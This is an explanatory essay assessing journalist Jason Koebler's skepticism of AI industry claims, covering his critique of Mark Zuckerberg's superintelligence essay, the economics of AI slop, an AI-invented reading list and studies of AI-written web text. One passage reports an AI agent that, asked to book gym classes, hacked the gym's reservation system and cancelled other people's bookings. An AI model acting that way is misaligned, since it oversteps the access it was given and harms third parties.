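# Jason Koebler's skepticism of AI industry hype and AGI claims

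## Who is Jason Koebler, and what does the skepticism consist of?

Jason Koebler is a technology journalist and one of the four founders of 404 Media, a small online news company. Since late 2023 he has written regularly about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, video or music on request. He writes mostly about what people do with it, such as posting spam for money, selling undercover bots to police, and filling newspaper supplements with books that do not exist. He also writes, usually with scorn, about what AI companies promise. Critics of the industry call much of this "AI hype", meaning claims about what AI can or will do that go beyond the evidence and benefit the people who make them.

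The word "skepticism" can cover at least four different claims about AI, and Koebler holds some of them far more firmly than others.

### From Motherboard to 404 Media

Koebler spent ten years at Motherboard, Vice's technology site, four as a staff writer and six as editor-in-chief, according to the founders' biographies at 404 Media. He covered the ticket scalping industry and the right-to-repair campaign, which seeks to let owners fix their own devices, among other subjects. A speaker's biography at the Computer History Museum lists his subjects as consumer rights, generative AI, privacy, internet culture and public records. It also credits him as executive producer of *Encounters*, a Netflix series about the search for alien life. Neither biography mentions a background in AI research. Koebler came to AI as a reporter on platforms and public records, which affects how much weight to give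 his claims about the technology itself, as opposed to its uses.

Vice filed for bankruptcy in 2023. That August, Koebler, Samantha Cole, Emanuel Maiberg and Joseph Cox, all from Motherboard, launched 404 Media, which they own. In their launch statement, they blamed the collapse of new media companies on "a growth-at-any-cost mentality", on venture capital invested at absurd valuations, and on the cost of offices, executives and consultants. They proposed to pay journalists to do journalism instead. Their distrust of investor-funded growth stories therefore predated most of the AI coverage, and they first applied it to their own industry.

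Each of 404 Media's founders put in $1,000, according to a blog post about *What We Learned In Our First Year of 404 Media*. The founders mostly ask readers to buy subscriptions, which start at $10 a month or $100 a year. The company also sells advertising on its website, free newsletters, podcast and social media accounts. Its daily newsletter reaches more than 90,000 people, according to its page for advertisers. It has a republishing partnership with *Wired* and sells some merchandise, which Koebler was still packing and mailing himself in August 2025, according to the company's second-anniversary post. DeleteMe, a privacy company, sponsored the third-anniversary events described in *We Are Going to Be Okay*. The business turned a profit within about six months, and in August 2026 Koebler wrote in *Behind the Blog* that "it is extremely working".

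The founders say that advertisers do not influence their journalism. Subscribers' influence is harder to avoid, since a company that depends on their money has reason to give them coverage they like. 404 Media also has its own grievance against generative AI. In January 2024 its journalists found AI-written rewrites of their articles on spam sites, some of them ranked above the originals in Google Search, and they began asking readers for an email address to keep the copying software out. These interests don't make any particular story wrong, but it is fair to consider them, since Koebler often asks who gains from a given account of AI.

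The founders' launch statement promised "ground-up reporting", which explains much about the later AI coverage. They reasoned that Amazon's drivers know more about a surveillance system in their vans than a public relations executive does, and that women whose likenesses have been stolen understand the technology's effects better than an AI startup does. This is a sensible way to find out what is happening, but it also tilts the coverage toward the present, because reporters cannot interview the victims of a technology that nobody has built yet.

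### Where the opinions appear

By late summer 2026, the author page at 404 Media listed 641 posts under Koebler's name. Many are reported stories based on documents, often obtained under freedom of information laws, and his opinion shows mainly in their headlines and asides. Others are essays, such as *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*. Simon Willison, a programmer who has been linking to Koebler's AI coverage since 2023, called it an "excellent, angry piece".

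A shared byline on "Behind the Blog" is poor evidence of what Koebler thinks. In this weekly column, the founders each write under their first name about how the week's stories came together or whatever else is on their minds. The September 11, 2026 edition, "How to Talk About AI Doom", lists all four founders in its byline, but in it Cole (2026) wrote about how a Barbie website responded to the September 11 attacks, and Cox recommended an oral history of that day.

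Views expressed on the weekly podcast also need careful attribution, because several people contribute to it. 404 Media's August 2026 episode *Mark Zuckerberg’s 'Superintelligent' AI Future That No One Wants* covers an article by Koebler, then one by Maiberg, and then a story by Cox for subscribers only. Guests contribute too. At a live recording of the podcast, Gita Jackson predicted that AI "will have to plateau because it's drawing on us", a forecast that a listener might expect from Koebler.

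Koebler also gives interviews elsewhere, including to Paris Marx, who hosts Tech Won't Save Us, a podcast critical of the technology industry. In the episode *How Brainrot AI is Upending the Internet*, they discussed the people who build businesses on AI-generated images.

### The terms of the argument

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, commonly means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks, but Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions "all over the map": some people mean human-level intelligence, others AI that exceeds people in every area, others AI that is good at economically useful thinking, and a few mean a new form of life. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

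Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at almost every mental task. Companies have adopted the word too. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that people would be able to use "superintelligence beyond human capacity" within the next few years. He described it as a tool that each person uses for their own goals.

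Other people use the same word for a danger. Existential risk here means the risk that AI kills all people or permanently ends human control of the future. AI safety is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI, often with existential risk in mind. In everyday use, "AI safety" can refer only to existential risk. For example, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reporting on a gathering in the San Francisco Bay Area, used it for the cause of people who think superintelligent AI might lead to human extinction.

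Koebler's beat also includes AI slop and AI agents. AI slop is low-quality text, images or video that people generate in bulk, usually to earn money from clicks or views. The standard example is "Shrimp Jesus", a run of surreal Facebook pictures that drew thousands of likes and comments. 404 Media takes credit for establishing slop as a genre. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or spending money, rather than only answering in a chat. In *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet*, Koebler (2026) described agents as "things that can go out and do things on the internet".

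### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls Koebler an AI skeptic might mean he thinks that companies' visions of AI serve the companies, that the promised benefits will not arrive as described, that AI's abilities are overstated, or that present harms such as spam, false information, lost work and surveillance deserve more attention than predicted ones. These claims are separate, since a person could think AI enormously capable and still regard every corporate essay about it as advertising.

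Koebler says outright that the visions serve the companies. On August 10, 2026, he replied to Zuckerberg's essay in 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence*, writing that Zuckerberg posts such essays "for purposes that serve his own company". This claim about motive gives readers grounds to check the forecast more carefully, though a forecast that serves the company can still come true.

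He is just as direct about the promised benefits. In the same article, he wrote that believing things will go as Zuckerberg suggests "requires one to have been recently concussed", or else to ignore how people use the technology today. He says the same of most "utopian" essays from Silicon Valley. He doubts whether people will want these products or use them decently, an objection that would stand even if the engineering worked perfectly.

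Koebler is much more reserved about the claim that AI's abilities are overstated, which is probably the one most readers associate with the word "skeptic". On September 15, 2026, he wrote that "it is indisputable that new frontier models can do more stuff", frontier models being the most advanced ones. He described one camp that thinks the singularity (roughly, the point at which AI progress escapes human control) has arrived, and another that thinks AI is still a "stochastic parrot", a machine that strings likely words together without understanding them. He joined neither, and said that for the moment it did not matter whether AI was "reasoning".

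His older work contains harsher judgments, but they concern particular products. In January 2025, he described Meta's AI characters on Instagram and Facebook, which had stopped posting ten months earlier, as "capable only of posting utterly bland and at times offensive content". It would be a stretch to read this remark about one failed product as a theory of what AI can or cannot become.

Koebler's September 2026 article opens with the "more than 10 percent chance" of human extinction that people had been debating that week, and contrasts this with AI's "100% chance of being annoying as hell". He says explicitly that the damage from AI is certain and already here, but only implies that it deserves more attention than extinction. He doesn't tell readers anywhere in the article to stop worrying about extinction, and he addresses it to them "regardless of how you feel about this AI dooming".

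His choice of stories points the same way, although this is an inference, not something he has said. Of 24 posts listed under his name at 404 Media in the summer of 2026, twelve on the August page and twelve from earlier in the season, nine are about automated license plate readers. Most of those readers are made by Flock, a company whose AI-enabled cameras police use across the United States. Seven posts are "Behind the Blog" columns, seven concern generative AI, and one is about a union. Only one headline, the one on Zuckerberg's essay, mentions superintelligence. He may pick these subjects because he thinks they matter most, but he could equally pick them because he has sources and public records for them and none inside an AI laboratory.

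Two of Koebler's claims are in tension. If AI's abilities are overstated, agents should be too clumsy to do much damage, but his complaint about agents in 2026 is that they now have the power and the permissions to bother everyone. His case for attending to present harms therefore gets stronger as the technology improves, and citing the latest impressive result mostly doesn't address it.

Koebler doubts the people who announce AGI and the life they say will follow from it. He does not appear to have published any statement on whether or when AGI will come. His September 2026 article mentions the singularity by name but gives no forecast. He may have made a passing remark in his more than 640 posts or on his weekly podcast, some of which are for subscribers only. But nothing he is known to have written suggests that he thinks AGI is far off or impossible, as skeptics are commonly assumed to.

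### Timeline

Willison's weblog supplies the entries up to May 2026, except the one for spring 2025.

- December 2023: Koebler reports that Facebook pages are using AI to copy other people's photographs in hundreds of variants.
- June 2024: he covers the record labels' lawsuit against the AI music generators Suno and Udio.
- July 2024: he calls Facebook the "Zombie Internet", his name for a place where people, bots and people using AI mix and cannot be told apart.
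- August 2024: he traces Facebook slop to creators who earn bonus payments from the platform.
- January 2025: he describes Meta's abandoned AI characters.
- Spring 2025: his posts at 404 Media include a story on AI-powered undercover bots for police and a live panel on slop at the SXSW festival.
- May 2025: he reports that the *Chicago Sun-Times* has printed an AI-generated reading list of nonexistent books.
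- May 2026: he extends the "Zombie Internet" idea well beyond Facebook in *Your AI Use Is Breaking My Brain*.
- August 2026: he answers Zuckerberg's superintelligence essay.
- September 2026: he writes that AI agents are already ruining the internet.
- October 2026: Koebler (2026), in *ChatGPT Says 404 Media Is Tech Support for Huge Corporations*, takes up a chatbot's mistake about his own company.
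- November 2026: Koebler (2026), in *Google's Customized AI TV Channel, Starring You*, turns to AI-generated video with the user as protagonist.

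## What does Koebler say about AI companies' promises, and is it right?

Koebler's August 10, 2026 article on Mark Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* is a good test of his skepticism because anyone can compare the two texts. He is largely right about why Zuckerberg wrote the essay, but plainly wrong about one thing he accuses Zuckerberg of ignoring.

### What Zuckerberg promises

The main promise is a personal AI agent for everyone. Zuckerberg writes that it will work "24/7 on your behalf" on relationships, health, career, finances and hobbies, and that people will reach it through any device, including glasses. His own agent monitors his sleep and gives him feedback as he trains. It also plans recipes for him and his daughter to bake at weekends, orders the ingredients, and offers suggestions while they bake. He also promises a tutor "with a PhD in every subject" and free versions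 for billions of people, and predicts that AI will increase employment over time.

Some of these are commitments Meta could keep or break, such as a private mode in which even Meta cannot see what a person tells the agent. Others are forecasts about the whole economy, which no company controls. At least one is hard to make sense of. Zuckerberg says that auctioning computing power beyond what the free version offers will guarantee everyone "the lowest price possible" and also direct the capacity to whatever people collectively value most. But an auction gives scarce computing power to whoever will pay more. Fortune (2026) reported that critics derided the document as "fantastical".

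### What the essay is for

In 404 Media, Koebler wrote that Zuckerberg meant the essay to "defend against general backlash to AI but also to Meta's own practices". He says Zuckerberg is defending or selling Meta's glasses, AI agents, data centers, and open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. The list is accurate, though the essay mentions glasses only twice in 6,500 words.

Events that day support his reading. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta also announced it was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg launched a $1 billion fund for US communities, hoping to calm the backlash against data centers.

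Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a newsletter column about the same essay, makes the charge more specific by matching four of Zuckerberg's policy proposals to things Meta wants. Faster data center construction would help its computing business, and export controls on chips hold back its Chinese rivals. Looser limits on training data would help it against creators who are suing over the use of their work. Legal protection for distillation (training one model on another's outputs) would let Meta learn from competitors that are ahead of it.

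The match isn't perfect. Zuckerberg opposes restrictions on access to foreign open models, even though they would spare Meta some competition. He also gives Meta's board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models. That probably limits his power less than it seems to, since he acknowledges in the same passage that Meta is "a founder-controlled company".

Suspicion about a company's motives is most useful when it leads someone to check the company's claims. Zuckerberg reports that teachers in Richland Parish, Louisiana, where Meta is building a large data center, received a $50,000 bonus this year out of the extra tax revenue. Platformer, drawing on reporting by the *New York Times*, adds what he left out: dozens of non-disclosure agreements, up to $10 billion in sales-tax breaks, and no public meetings before state officials unveiled the deal. Even if the bonus is real,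 it may be a poor guide to whether the deal was good for the parish.

### What Koebler says Zuckerberg leaves out

Koebler first complains that Zuckerberg does not "even gesture at" the possibility that some people don't want an AI agent working on their hobbies. He is right. Zuckerberg comes closest when he says that people won't adopt agents they don't trust, but a person can trust an agent completely and still prefer to choose the cake recipe. 404 Media made a similar complaint in its unsigned description of that week's podcast episode: "They don't sound fun at all."

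His second complaint is that Zuckerberg "does not consider" that perhaps not everyone would use agents for good. This is false. Zuckerberg has a section on misuse, in which he writes that people in a free society "will have tools that can be used for good or harm". He discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons, and proposes that AI labs give the government early versions of new models so that it can find and fix security holes before release. He also proposes that labs help the police identify people who misuse their systems. Koebler could fairly have called these measures inadequate.

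Koebler's own examples suggest a better objection. He mentions agents that "endlessly spam humans", and an Australian man who asked his agent to sign him up for gym classes. The agent hacked the gym's reservation system and canceled other people's bookings. Zuckerberg's section on misuse covers hackers and terrorists, but not spam or an ordinary customer whose agent goes too far in carrying out a request. The man at the gym wasn't a bad actor, but he got what he wanted while other people lost their bookings. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's essay, which defines alignment (making an AI system behave as people intend) as "helping each person achieve their goals, not ours". Zuckerberg adds that there are "important legal and safety boundaries", but he says little about where they lie.

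His general answer is that agents will keep one another in check. He argues that courts would be less fair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one. At the gym, this would mean that the gym's own AI secures the booking system and the other members' agents defend their places. That might work eventually, but for now the gym still has its existing software and a limited number of places in the class.

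Koebler also writes that believing Zuckerberg requires believing that "thousands of years of human nature will suddenly shift". Zuckerberg's argument is nearly the opposite, since it depends on people continuing to compete as they always have. Daly makes a sounder criticism in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, pointing out that Zuckerberg offers only two options: a small elite controls superintelligence, or Meta distributes it to everyone. Governments could also regulate high-risk uses, require independent audits, or make companies liable for harm their products cause.

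### The AI profiles nobody followed

Meta had made a smaller promise of this kind before. In September 2023 it introduced 28 AI characters with their own Instagram and Facebook profiles, including "Grandpa Brian", supposedly a retired textile businessman, and a dating coach called Carter. According to Engadget's *Meta sends its AI-generated profiles to hell where they belong*, the characters were meant to have "unique interests and personalities" and to chat with users. They stopped posting in April 2024. A Meta spokesperson told 404 Media that the company had deleted 15 of them by January 2025 (summarized in Slashdot's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*).

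Hardly anyone noticed until a Meta executive, Connor Hayes, told the *Financial Times* at the end of 2024 that the company expected AI characters to have bios and profile pictures and share content, much as human accounts do. People went looking for such characters and found the old ones. One was "Liv", whose profile described a "proud Black queer momma of 2". A *Washington Post* columnist asked it how Meta had trained it, then posted the answers. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) reported that Meta was deleting the accounts amid the backlash.

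Many people mistook the old profiles for the new product, and PC Gamer pointed out that they were left over from a 2023 test. Koebler got this right, writing in 404 Media that the profiles had been up for "well over a year" and that users had "almost universally ignored them". He was less careful about motive, describing the bots as designed "with the express purpose to pollute" Meta's platforms. It is hard to believe that anyone at Meta had that purpose, since wanting people to spend more time on Instagram is enough to explain the product.

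The episode is fair evidence that Meta can badly misjudge what its users want from AI, but weak evidence about the personal agents of 2026, which run on much better models and do chores instead of posting pictures. It is also only one failed trial, and companies often abandon trial products.

### From motive to doubt

The headline of Koebler's article on Zuckerberg's essay is followed by a line describing a future "that is primarily good for Meta". Zuckerberg gains if people accept his forecast, so he had a reason to publish it whether or not it was true. The fact that he published it is therefore not much evidence that it is true, and anyone who wants to believe it should look for evidence elsewhere. Many readers will go further and take Meta's interest as a reason to disbelieve the essay, but this reasoning doesn't seem to show that the forecast is false.

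Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a forecast a 30% chance of being right before the company says anything. If the company would publish it 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, then seeing it published should raise the reader's estimate only to about 31%. If the company would publish a wrong forecast just 10% of the time, the same announcement should raise the estimate to about 80%. A strong commercial motive puts the reader in the first situation, where the announcement is nearly worthless as evidence. But the announcement should lower the estimate below 30% only if the reader has some reason to think that companies make such claims *more* often when they are wrong.

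Koebler has offered a reason of that kind about a different industry. In 404 Media's *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real* (2025), he argued that news publishers were embracing AI out of desperation. In a passage reprinted by the blog beSpacific, he guessed that their executives have to tell investors and staff that they are bullish "because everything else they have tried hasn't worked". If so, their enthusiasm is a sign of trouble. He also reported that ChatGPT had sent 404 Media about 1,600 pageviews and one paying subscriber in almost two years. One small site's traffic can't settle what AI will do for publishing, but this is a stronger argument than the reply to Zuckerberg because Koebler gives evidence that doesn't depend on anybody's motives.

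Zuckerberg's position is different from the publishers'. In *Muse Wonder*, an October 2026 interview with Cheeky Pint, he recalled deciding to spend "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before he had seen the models it would pay for. Someone who was only posing would be unlikely to spend that much, so the spending is evidence that he believes much of what he writes. But it also gives him a strong reason to keep believing it, and he could be sincere and still be wrong about the future.

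Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the subcultures of the AI industry, thinks the press has become too quick to dismiss AI companies' claims as self-interested. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, Sun said that news organizations have "PTSD from the crypto era", when promises to change the world mostly went unfulfilled and fraud was common. When she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She thinks this suspicion is becoming a bias of its own. Her remedy is to talk to every group with a stake in the question, including companies, academics, policymakers, both political parties and independent experts. When many of them agree, as they do about AI's risks for cybersecurity, the claim probably isn't hype.

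Sun is right that the question does harm when an editor treats it as an answer. The best reply is that companies have earned some of the suspicion, and Sun's own account supports this. She often hears people ask, "Where is the cancer cure?" AI executives keep talking about curing all diseases, she says, and "at a certain point, you're just not a credible actor anymore". A record of unfulfilled promises is a better reason for doubt than a motive, because it is direct evidence of how often such promises come true. But it only applies to promises of the same kind, so the missing cancer cure is little reason to doubt a test score that outsiders have checked.

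Sun's remedy might catch errors like Koebler's mistake about misuse. He had decided what the essay was for, and then described it as having less substance than it has. Scorn may have made this easier. In March 2026 his colleague Samantha Cole interviewed the AI critics Emily Bender and Alex Hanna for the 404 Media podcast about, among other things, "why ridicule works to keep big tech's claims in check". Perhaps ridicule does work on readers who would otherwise defer to a billionaire, but it is equally effective at discrediting the parts of an essay that deserve a serious answer.

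### Does the criticism require doubting AGI?

Harsh criticism of AI companies' promises doesn't require doubting that AI will be powerful, and Platformer's column on Zuckerberg's essay is the clearest example. The columnist is about as rude as Koebler, calling the essay "facile" and "self-serving", but agrees with Zuckerberg that AI will give people remarkable creative tools, help them organize their lives and advance academic research. The column's main objection is that Zuckerberg takes superintelligence too lightly, treating it as something to hand out widely when developers already have trouble controlling the agents they test. This objection gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to become.

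The columnist also has an interest, having disclosed a fiancé who works at Anthropic, one of Meta's competitors. But a motive isn't enough to refute a claim, whether in the column or the essay. Readers can check the tax breaks and the non-disclosure agreements for themselves, just as they should check Zuckerberg's claims.

In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, made a version of the argument that does doubt AGI. It argued that companies keep AGI permanently "on the horizon" because this keeps investment coming. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The institute also argued that warnings about existential risk help companies by making flawed systems look all-powerful. That may be so, but if both boasts and warnings count as marketing, then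 so does almost anything a company could say about powerful AI, and calling it marketing is no longer informative.

Koebler's reply to Zuckerberg, with its story of an agent hacking a gym, is closer to Platformer's column than to AI Now's argument.

### What AI could do by December 2026

AI Now's version has held up less well than Koebler's. AI Now dismissed tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as measures of "a very narrow ability to answer clear, closed-ended questions". Since then, models have done far better on tests and have also done work that no test covers.

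When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the reasoning test *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a test setup adapted to it. ARC Prize verified the result, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Even these lower scores are a very large increase in eight months.

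Mathematics has moved just as fast. On the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Platformer reported that an unreleased Anthropic model had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. By the end of November, the hypothesis itself had been proved with AI. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026). The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI gains from the publicity, but that doesn't affect whether the proof passes.

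Nobody had the answers to these problems, unlike closed-ended exam questions, so the results support Zuckerberg's claim that AI would "increasingly help discover new knowledge", at least in mathematics. The results came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so they are better evidence that very capable AI is arriving than that Meta will deliver it.

### What people and companies have gained

There is much less evidence of benefit. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey reported that the share of companies seeing any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI and would benefit from reporting a higher number, which makes this one somewhat more believable. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about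 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. The gain from construction comes from spending money on AI rather than from using it. Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

Both findings have limits as a test of Zuckerberg's promises. McKinsey published before the most impressive results of the autumn, and companies usually need time to reorganize around a new tool. An agent that helps a father and daughter bake a cake would also never appear in a company's operating profit, however much they enjoyed it. What the figures do count against is the suggestion that broad prosperity follows quickly once the technology is good enough. (The evidence on jobs, which is mixed, belongs with the harms Koebler reports.)

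The closest thing to a test of personal agents is whether people adopt them. 404 Media used the title of its August podcast episode to describe a future "That No One Wants". In October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's agent, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). Although the figure comes from Meta, it suggests that many people are at least interested. But people can set up an account without finding the agent useful, and Meta's AI character Grandpa Brian stopped posting after only about seven months.

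## Which present harms does Koebler report, and how strong is the evidence?

Koebler's evidence is strongest when he explains how a particular scheme works. His accounts of spam, invented books and police surveillance rest on documents, payment records and admissions, and other newsrooms have confirmed several of them. His claims about how large a problem is are weaker, because he often judges from his own feeds and his friends' experience. Researchers have since measured how much of the web's text comes from AI, but the statistics on jobs conflict, and there are few public measurements of AI images and video on social media, where his reporting on slop began. The harm he documents most thoroughly, police use of license plate cameras, has little to do with generative AI.

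### How AI slop makes money

The business usually starts with a tutorial. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (August 2024) describes a Hindi YouTube video in which the influencer Gyan Abhishek scrolls through a Facebook page full of AI-generated pictures of starving people and tells viewers to make one like it. He says that Indian audiences are emotional and will share such pictures, and that American traffic earns more from advertisers. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, which summarizes Koebler's investigation, reports that other people sell written guides or share prompts on Telegram.

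The student then makes pictures with a tool such as Microsoft's AI Image Creator and posts dozens a day, sometimes from several accounts. Facebook may invite an account that posts consistently into its Creator Bonus Program, which pays for popular posts. Many posts earn a few cents, but one man made $431 from a picture of a train made of leaves. The pictures reach an audience through Facebook's ranking algorithm, the software that selects what each person sees. It shows people posts from pages they never followed, and in spring 2024 Zuckerberg said that such recommendations made up about 30% of the Facebook feed.

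Meta told 404 Media that it encourages creators to use AI for "high-quality content" and acts against fake engagement. But the company earns advertising money when people view slop, so it has less reason to remove it.

How much a typical spammer earns is unclear. Abhishek promised $100 for 1,000 likes, which Koebler thought was greatly exaggerated after seeing several creators' payment pages. A few influencers gave Dexter Thomas, whose 2025 article 404 Media republished, a figure of $100 to $120 per million views on Instagram. Thomas followed an account that posted fake videos of the Los Angeles fires and got about 94 million views in roughly a day. At those rates, the views would be worth about $9,400 to $11,300. The account also sold a $19.99 course on how to do the same.

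People who sell courses have reason to exaggerate, and people who failed rarely make videos about it. Willison noted that Koebler set up his own page using prompts from the tutorials and it flopped. Still, there is independent evidence that some people earn a lot. In Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025), a computer science student in the Philippines said he had made $9,000 in one month from AI videos about a kitten, more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expected to get.

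### Slop as a brute force attack

Koebler's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, published by 404 Media in March 2025, argues that slop is a brute force attack on feeds and search engines. Such an attack breaks into an account by trying 0000, then 0001, and so on until something works. Someone who spends days on a video needs it to succeed, while someone using AI can make ten more in seconds and copy whichever one takes off. Koebler's leading example is a short Instagram video, with 362 million views, in which a strange creature turns into a spider and then a giraffe inside a shopping mall.

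Spammers can expect a viral post sooner because they post so much. Suppose one post in 5,000 goes viral. A person who posts once a day will wait almost 14 years for a hit on average, while a person who posts 200 times a day will wait 25 days. Even if the spammer's posts are ten times less likely to go viral, the average wait is only about eight months.

There is good evidence that spammers think this way. Koebler quotes marketing emails from a 17-year-old who boasts of making eight to ten videos in under half an hour while others spend five or six hours on one. The boast describes the strategy, though it is weak evidence about profits. The Los Angeles fire account also worked by trial and error. When posts of firefighters holding baby animals drew fewer views, it switched to animals fleeing on their own, and later to Gaza.

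Ranking algorithms also make some failures look like successes. In a follow-up quoted in *You Are Just a Guest on Meta’s A.I.-Filled Platforms*, Koebler pointed out that people linger on a horrifying video, comment on it and send it to friends. The algorithm counts this as interest, even though many of those people would rather not have seen the video.

Koebler goes too far, though, when he says the intended audience is algorithms, "not human beings". The student with the kitten earns money from AI without much brute force. He makes one or two clips a day and spends an hour or two on each. He has nearly 600,000 subscribers, and presumably many of them like the kitten.

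Koebler also told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that "discoverability on the internet has already started to collapse" and that slop is crushing artists and photographers by drawing attention away from them. This is plausible, but he gives no before-and-after figures for anyone's audience. He wrote in the brute force article that he saw almost nothing real on Instagram Reels anymore, but a reporter who looks at slop for work will be shown a lot of it. In 2024, a few likes from one of his test accounts made at least 80% of its feed AI-generated. His better evidence, though a small sample, comes from a brand-new account, where six of the first ten posts were AI spam.

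### The Zombie Internet test

In 2024 Koebler tried to find out whether the accounts commenting "Amen" under pictures of Shrimp Jesus belonged to real people. He reported in 404 Media that he messaged about 300 accounts that had commented on bizarre AI images and got four replies. One was a thumbs-up that the sender then withdrew, one was "your welcome", one was "ok", and one was "Hi Jason. This is my account and this is not fake". The sender of that last message answered no further questions.

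What four replies mean depends on how many real people would answer such a message. If half would, only about 3% of the commenters were real. If one in 20 would, the figure is about 27%, and if only one in 75 would, every commenter could have been real. (This assumes that all four replies came from people, and a bot could easily have written "ok".)

Koebler had some reason to expect more replies. He usually gets answers when he contacts sources on Facebook, and all five people he messaged about posting AI spam on LinkedIn replied. But sources often have a reason to talk to a reporter, while these commenters got a message from a stranger. Many of their profiles placed them in countries such as Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia, so some may not have read English. After every 20 or so messages, Facebook also blocked him from sending more for hours, and it may have hidden some of them as spam.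 For comparison, he needed to send the same message to 300 people who had commented on ordinary photographs.

Koebler did make that comparison with profiles, and it is more convincing than the messages. People who argued about the joists in an AI-altered photograph of an unfinished deck had profiles showing families, funerals and birthday parties. Few of the accounts commenting on the bizarre images had any recent public activity of their own. One woman posted about her life only in Greenlandic while her account commented on AI spam only in English, which made Koebler suspect that someone had hijacked it.

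Independent researchers found some of the same signs. Renee DiResta and Josh Goldstein at Stanford studied 120 pages that posted AI spam and found that 46 had changed their names, often from names about a completely different subject. One page, stolen from a metal tour company, gained 328,000 followers in a week. DiResta was certain that such overnight jumps came from click farms, which sell fake engagement.

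There were certainly fake accounts, but nobody knows what share of the commenters they made up. Koebler called his conclusions "educated guesses" and said he could not tell what was happening across all of Facebook. His term "Zombie Internet" fits the evidence better than the "Dead Internet" theory, in which bots mostly talk to other bots, because he found real people in the comments.

### The books that didn't exist

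In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list that recommended nonexistent books by real authors, including *Tidewater*, a climate novel attributed to Isabel Allende, and *The Last Algorithm*, a thriller attributed to Andy Weir. Koebler reported in 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist* that the freelancer who compiled the list admitted using AI. The first ten of the 15 titles were fake, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025).

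The evidence is very strong, since the writer confessed and anyone can check whether the books exist. Fortune (2025) reported that the list also ran in *The Philadelphia Inquirer* and that King Features, which distributed it, fired the writer. An executive at the *Sun-Times*' owner told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section, because they assumed King Features had an editorial process. A chatbot invented the books, but the newspapers printed them because nobody caught the error.

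The mistake also wasted other people's time. A reference librarian later told 404 Media that readers had been coming in to ask for the invented titles.

### How much of the web is AI text?

Several research groups have tried to measure how common such text is, which one reading list can't show. The largest study, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. The researchers ran the pages through two AI detectors, which look for patterns typical of AI writing. Because detectors make mistakes, they estimated the error rates from texts of known origin and from pages that predate ChatGPT, and corrected for them. They concluded that 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points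 a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages from July 2026, whereas Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for pages only in English a month later. Both groups used Common Crawl and the same detector, Open Pangram. But the Pew team reported the share of pages that the detector flagged, without correcting for its errors, and the other group also left out very short pages. It isn't clear that these differences explain a threefold gap. Visokay and colleagues give a range of 22.9% to 24.4% for the whole web, which looks too narrow given how much the estimate depends on method.

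The Pew Research Center also found AI text on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. But only about 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that they aren't a random subset. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 35% for new websites in mid-2025, using the Internet Archive and a commercial detector.

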